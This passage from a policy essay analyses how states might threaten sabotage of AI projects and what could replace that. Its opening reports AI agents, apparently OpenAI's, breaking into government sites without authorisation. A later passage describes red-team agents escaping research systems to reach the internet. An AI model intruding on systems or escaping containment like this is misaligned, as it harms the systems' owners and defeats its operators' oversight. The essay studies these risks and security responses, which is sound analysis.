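Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, also found a crude and unsuccessful attack on an Education Department site by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. It found uncontrolled activity at the Justice and Commerce departments and at the sites of five states, though it could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. The target can also be a matter of chance. OpenAI describes a hacking test in which an outside evaluator's fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and a configuration error gave the model internet access.

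By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That record would help Washington persuade a rival that another intrusion was an accident. It would also make it easier for government hackers to pass off an operation as the work of a runaway agent. A rival that feared this might treat every intrusion from an American AI company as deliberate.

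### When a state answers for a company

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for a company's acts in three main situations: the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the act as its own. Being based in a state's territory is not enough to make the state responsible for a company. A state may also be at fault for its own inaction. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far that duty covers hacking.

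Australia would have a weak claim against the United States over the Medicare breach, since there is no sign that the US government ordered or knew about it. The claim would be stronger if American officials learned that a company's agents were still breaking into foreign systems and did nothing. Clayton has said that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible. That rule is sensible domestically, but a foreign government might take it to mean that the US government is disclaiming responsibility.

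A state would also find it hard to justify sabotage legally, because international law allows countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation, and no treaty forbids a company to train a powerful model. The saboteur could instead plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. This plea does not depend on who runs the project, but a state could rarely prove imminent peril with a forecast about a company's next model.

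### A data centre in a third country

Suppose an American company trains its most advanced model in a Gulf state and China wants the company to stop. The host controls the land and electricity, while the United States has authority over the company and the export of its chips. China could threaten either government, but an attack on the data center would hit a state that may have no ambition to build superintelligence, and could bring that state's allies into the dispute.

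The host country may be easier to deter than the United States, because it would bear much of the damage from an attack and gain little from the project's success. If it values hosting the project at 5 and the damage from an attack at 50, it should refuse once it thinks the chance of an attack exceeds 10 percent. The American government might accept a much higher risk for a share in lasting dominance. But a refusal may only move the project, since the company can take its model to another host or back to the United States. A host might also disperse the project instead of refusing it, as the UAE has considered doing with its planned AI campus.

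The US government could gain more control over such a project through its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced chips might need a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep working, so that stolen or smuggled ones become useless. If the government could order a supplier to withhold those signatures, it could stop an American company's work abroad without the host country's help. But few host countries would want a foreign government to be able to disable chips on their soil, so they would have a reason to buy other chips when they could.

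### A company with civilian and military customers

A company that works for the armed forces is a more tempting target for rival states, and its own government will find it harder to restrain. Officials who depend on its models for intelligence or planning will hesitate to order a halt. They could put pressure on the company by withholding military contracts, but this would hurt their own forces.

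A rival that wanted to spare ordinary consumer services would also struggle to decide which part of the company to threaten. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, and that inspectors could tell them apart only by intruding on both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Companies might accept this to win government customers or keep access to foreign markets, so governments would not have to rely entirely on orders.

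Keeping military work on separate hardware would make it easier to spare hospitals and banks from sabotage, but it would do little to prevent an intelligence recursion, which is MAIM's main red line. A company could still run one on its civilian computers.

### Security that keeps models in and saboteurs out

MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, but companies have their own reasons to fix their vulnerabilities. After its September incident, OpenAI barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. It also had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between machines and reach the internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. These measures, which were meant to contain the company's own models, would also make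 it harder for a foreign agency to break into its systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. They advise against trying to build security that could keep out a superpower, but they recommend layered defences and strict limits on who can access a model. For a project that attempted a recursion, they suggest cutting all connections to the outside world so that the AI could not copy itself elsewhere. This would be a sensible precaution against an AI escaping, but it would also block much of the remote access that their preferred forms of sabotage depend on.

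For now the conflict is limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October, so the company was still far from secure against a superpower. OpenAI also published its reasons for strengthening its security and let in outside testers, which gave a rival less cause for alarm than if it had done the work in secret. But each escape gives companies another reason to improve their security. A government that wanted to preserve MAIM would eventually have to tell a company to stay vulnerable to foreign hackers, and it is hard to imagine the company's customers accepting that.

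### Whether the threat would lead governments to take control

Events in 2026 support the conclusion that private control prevents foreign threats from changing what companies do, at least in the United States. Trump rejected a slowdown, the companies' commitments were voluntary, and OpenAI stopped and restarted training for its own reasons.

A state might still deter a company directly rather than through its government. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and would earn $15 billion if it succeeded. The company would expect to lose money if the chance of sabotage exceeded one in three. In the earlier example of a state seeking dominance, sabotage without further punishment had to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter the state. Companies may therefore be easier to deter than governments, because they expect ordinary profits and have to answer to investors. They lose this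 difference if they believe that whoever builds the first superintelligence will gain everything, or if a government that wants to build it first agrees to cover their losses.

A believable threat would also give governments a reason to take control of private projects. A president who learned that a private training run might provoke an attack on American soil would want a say in whether it went ahead. The US government already has a task force under its intelligence chief and is considering mandatory reports, although it took these steps after accidents by companies' agents, not because of foreign threats. Actual sabotage could lead it to intervene much more.

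Government control would repair the second and third links in the chain, but a government might use it to race. If Washington took over the leading laboratories, moved them behind military security and combined their chips, it would create something close to the AI Manhattan Project that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack. It would also be legally responsible for what the project did. A narrower power to license the largest projects and halt them would fit MAIM better, because the government could enforce a red line without owning the research. It would still need to show rivals that it was using this power, and in 2026 it had not yet asked Congress for such a power.

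## Changes and alternatives meant to make the standoff safer

Critics of MAIM have proposed several ways to change or replace it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves hope that inspections and joint off-switches will follow the first crude threats of sabotage. The proposals differ mainly in which weakness of MAIM they treat as the worst.

| Design | Weakness it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
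|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier red line (MIRI) | A vague line that gives little warning | Delay to many ordinary uses of AI | Whether states would risk war over chips |
| Restraint and resilience (Mazarr) | Fear of being attacked first | Protection, and giving up the option of attack | A rival's reckless project |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | The belief that falling behind is fatal | Heavy spending in advance | Accidents that affect everyone |
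| Hardening and retaliation (described by Wildeford and Delaney) | Vulnerability to sabotage | A higher risk of major war | Covert attacks; the rival's fear of dominance |
| A verified agreement with off-switches | Mistaken attacks and mistrust | Intrusive inspection; slower AI | Hidden projects; enforcement |

### Moving the red line back to chips

MIRI's April 2025 revision keeps the threat of sabotage but applies it to advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, to deter states from developing advanced AI at all.

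The change would help with several items on MIRI's checklist for deterrence. As long as frontier AI needs many chips, a state could not reach superintelligence without crossing the line. Factories and large data centres are easier to find than a recursion, and governments could state the limit as a number. Sabotage would also do longer-lasting damage, because a developer can restart a training run from a saved copy but cannot quickly replace a chip factory.

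It is less clear that a government would carry out the threat. It would be risking war over chips that most buyers want for ordinary purposes. The attack would also plainly be preventive, since it would come years before anyone could use the chips to dominate the world.

An earlier line would also change the mistakes states make. Spies looking for a recursion may wrongly conclude that a rival has begun one. They would seldom misidentify a giant data centre, but its owner would probably not be seeking dominance. If 5 percent of such sites were part of a bid for dominance, a rule against all of them would stop 19 harmless projects for every dangerous one. Companies would at least know the rule in advance and could avoid breaking it.

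MIRI also observes that neither power is likely to accept inferiority, since China wants to match or exceed the United States in science and technology. A freeze on chip production would preserve any lead the United States already had in installed chips. An equal cap on computing power would be fairer to China, but American companies would have to switch off more machines to meet it. MIRI sees promise in combining threats with inducements, such as credible assurances that states will share the benefits of AI. Without such inducements, Chinese leaders could easily see the earlier line as an export control backed by force.

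### Restraint in place of threats

Mazarr would give up the threat of sabotage altogether. He argues that the Cold War standoff under MAD was stable because neither superpower could gain from a first strike, and that MAIM inverts this logic by making the first strike a standing policy. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to recreate the confidence that came from a second-strike capability.

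Mazarr's proposal would begin with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He does not expect these promises to remove the fear of attack on their own, because the two governments trust each other too little, but he thinks further measures could build on them. The governments could coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also use new AI capabilities with restraint, to avoid giving the impression that it meant to subjugate others.

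Mazarr would pair these promises with better intelligence. American agencies would track which fields of Chinese AI were advancing fastest, watch for signs of misuse or loss of control, and improve their ability to trace attacks. The United States would also keep investing in AI and in the social changes needed to use it well, so that it would not fall decisively behind and act out of desperation.

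The main proposal is to make the country more resilient. Besides protecting data centres, it would strengthen its power grids and computer networks, train its population, and prepare to recover from disasters and keep working when important systems fail. In the first-strike game, this improves the outcome for a state that waits and is attacked, so it has less reason to attack first out of fear. The protection works even if the rival breaks its promise.

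Mazarr's case depends on AI advancing gradually. He expects a series of separate dangers, few of them from great powers, rather than one sudden shift, and thought in early 2026 that the first might appear within months. The attack on Hugging Face that July fits his forecast well. But gradual progress does not guarantee that rivals will keep up. In the earlier example, a front-runner working at twice the ordinary pace extended a six-month lead to eighteen months within a year, without any dramatic breakthrough. Mazarr accepts that leaders might think differently if they faced a single profound threshold, and that their beliefs will matter at least as much as the facts.

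His proposal also offers little protection against a careless rival. If China began a recursion that seemed likely to escape control, an American government that kept its promise could warn, negotiate and prepare for the consequences, but it could not stop the project. Mazarr counts work on AI alignment and control as part of resilience, but that work would make American systems safer without necessarily making Chinese ones safer.

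### Surviving a rival's lead

In AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller similarly attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If a country could survive a period in second place, it would have less reason to race recklessly or to attack the country in first. The name recalls nuclear strategy, in which a force rides out an attack by surviving it and then retaliates.

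Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. They say they are not offering a plan to win the race or slow it down.

In the earlier example, attacking a rival's project was worth 15 to a government that counted subjugation as a loss of 100, and a 1.5 percent risk of a major war cancelled the benefit. If better defences reduced that loss to 40, the attack would be worth only 6, and a 0.6 percent risk of war would cancel the benefit.

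In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon suggests what those defences might be. He recommends investing in redundant communications and secure control systems, and protecting conventional missile forces as states protect nuclear ones, for instance by hiding and moving launchers. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders on land, because attacking troops have to expose themselves to better surveillance and more accurate fire.

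Fearon worries most about a state that could find every intruder in its own military networks while disabling its rival's communications and targeting. This might help it greatly in a conventional war, at least for a short time. He does not know whether this case is realistic, but a government that adopted Rideout would still have to prepare for it, without having seen the AI it was preparing to withstand.

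Karl Mueller explains in the same collection why protection is expensive. A government pays for a threat mainly if it has to carry it out, but it pays for defences in advance. The attacker can then choose the weakest point, so protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little. Companies may also resist spending on backup systems that make ordinary operations less efficient. Another RAND paper suggests that this spending could bring wider benefits, since firms and countries that manage AI risk well may gain an advantage as damaging incidents become more common.

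Defences against a rival's army might not protect a country from an AI that had escaped human control. Rideout also doesn't give safety researchers more time, because it doesn't slow AI development. China might struggle to tell an American programme to counter AI-enabled weapons from one to build them. But a government could begin most of this work without persuading its rival of anything, which makes Rideout easier to start than a treaty.

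### Threatening retaliation for sabotage

The United States could also refuse to accept a standoff in which its AI projects remain vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the government would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for rivals to judge how far those projects had advanced or where to strike.

Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. It would also keep a decisive American victory possible, whereas MAIM would preserve the present balance of power. Some American leaders might prefer instead to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, and might fear that negotiating under a Chinese threat would look like giving in to blackmail.

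The threat of retaliation would work best against large, open attacks. Mueller thinks American military power, including nuclear weapons, may already do much to discourage attempts to cripple the country's AI industry. But some attacks are too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and neither side knows exactly where the threshold lies.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack is worth 15 to the attacker. If the attack is covert, the victim has a 50 percent chance of identifying the attacker and then a 40 percent chance of retaliating as threatened. To deter the attack, the retaliation would have to inflict a loss of more than 75. For a missile attack, where nobody doubts who is responsible and the chance of retaliation is 90 percent, a loss of about 17 would be enough. The victim can't solve the problem just by threatening harsher retaliation, because a government is less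 likely to carry out a threat that could start a nuclear war.

Mueller discusses several ways to make retaliation more believable, and each has a serious drawback. Leaders can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, but they usually want to keep their freedom to decide. They can announce an exact red line, but a rival may then approach it safely. They can place AI facilities near civilians so that an attack seems more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping facilities away from civilians. In the extreme case, a state could automate its response, but then nobody could stop it after a mistake.

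Better attribution would help without most of these dangers. If the victim in the example could identify a covert attacker 90 percent of the time, the retaliation needed would fall from 75 to about 42. Mueller considers this ability clearly desirable, and it would be useful under any of the other designs.

Retaliation would not relieve the rival's fear of domination, and the secrecy and hardening that go with it could make that fear worse. Mueller warns that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival, and a strategy of retaliation gives up almost all of that reassurance.

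### Agreements and joint off-switches

A verified agreement would limit AI projects by consent, with inspections and perhaps a joint off-switch. In one possible design, chips at a declared site would run only while they kept receiving signed permission from both Washington and Beijing. If Beijing suspected a forbidden recursion, it could withhold permission, and the chips would stop while inspectors investigated.

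The main advantage of an off-switch over sabotage is that mistakes would do less harm. In the earlier example, a government that relied on spies alone and sabotaged every project it flagged would damage more than two harmless projects for each bid it stopped. With an off-switch, it could pause a harmless project for a few days and then let the work continue. The owner would also know who had stopped the chips, so it would have no reason to blame the wrong country.

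A government could abuse the switch to slow a competitor that had done nothing wrong. The two sides might discourage this by agreeing that any stop would apply to both countries' declared sites. They would also have to protect the switch from hackers. The switch would not work on undeclared chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technical, legal and institutional means needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Under its plan, states would build this capacity first and might later use it for a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI until researchers were justifiably confident that they could continue safely, which could take decades. Separating the two steps means that governments don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they start building the capacity. A government that doubts AI will escape control may still want to be able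 to stop terrorists from using it.

The same work rates the risk of war as low under an Off Switch and Halt and high under mutual threats of sabotage. It rates the risk of locking in bad political conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under both. It also acknowledges that an Off Switch and Halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. The low rating for war assumes that states have reached an agreement and are maintaining it, but the attempt to reach one could fail at a dangerous moment.

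### The case against arms control for AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party could exempt Chinese companies. China would also gain from a general slowdown because it is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them.

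Inspectors could correct this imbalance only if they could detect cheating. Dodge and Hochberg reply that the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign, with no change in equipment for an inspector to see. (They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing this example.) Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to work would expose too many secrets.

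The argument is strongest against rules about what people may do with a model, and weaker against limits on large data centres and new chips, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise without a treaty. But that policy also requires officials to know where the chips go. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Smuggling on that scale would be a problem for a treaty too, but it doesn't show that export controls would work better.

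Their historical evidence is more damaging. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to stop it, so better inspectors would not have helped.

### Whether an agreement needs a threat behind it

Hendrycks and Khoja conclude instead that an agreement needs deterrence behind it because enforcement is difficult. Manheim agrees that any treaty on superintelligence would be vulnerable, because a state could gain so much by cheating successfully.

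Suppose success is worth 100 to a cheater and inspectors stop every project they detect. If they detect 80 percent of violations, cheating loses on average only if the penalty exceeds 25. If they detect 95 percent, a penalty of just over 5 is enough. Better inspection therefore means a much smaller threat can deter cheating, but some penalty is still necessary unless detection is perfect or states also gain enough from keeping the agreement.

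States could punish a violation without sabotage, by cutting off trade or chip supplies or by withholding the violator's share of the benefits from AI. Under the ABM Treaty, each superpower could withdraw and build its own defences if the other cheated. That option would be less reassuring with superintelligence, because a state that resumed its own research after discovering a rival's recursion might already be years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that an agreement would need some way to stop a violation quickly, but that doesn't mean states should threaten each other with sabotage before they have tried to negotiate.

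Mueller adds that rewards can lose credibility as easily as threats, since governments may abandon agreements or cut off trade. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as each side behaves well. A yearly share of AI-designed medicines would therefore give a state more reason to comply than a single payment on signing.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

China and the United States have agreed on much smaller measures. In September 2026, teams led by Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for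 AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, which are similar. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither text limits what either country may build. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

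Bessent said in November that the purpose was to let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents and to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. The governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

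Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not conduct major military operations autonomously, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек в военных операциях* (2026). The article also reports Trump's statement that the two countries would introduce certain safety measures together. If both governments kept to this understanding, it would rule out fully automated military retaliation for sabotage, but it would not restrict a recursion at a private company.

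The channel could be most useful after an accident that looks like an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. A denial alone would not help much, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. Evidence such as computer logs could help more. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If an innocent American government would supply convincing logs 80 percent of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 20 percent of the time, receiving them should lower Beijing's estimate to 20 percent.

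The US government can tell China only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI itself took weeks to discover its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notified each other. Clayton's task force is still considering mandatory reporting, so the US rules may take a while.

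The governments also have to decide who will answer the messages. Economic officials have led the dialogue, but intelligence agencies or armed forces would carry out most sabotage. An official who didn't know about a covert operation might honestly deny it, and the other government would trust the channel less when it learned the truth. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

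Exchanging test results and methods could eventually help the two countries define a red line, since they would at least be measuring AI in similar ways. But these exchanges would not make a promise of restraint believable, prevent a government from hiding a project or reduce the advantage of winning a race. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

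A channel between the United States and China also leaves out other countries that might attack, such as Russia in the earlier example of the Texas data centre. China could have used the channel to offer evidence of its innocence before the United States retaliated, but it might not have had any.
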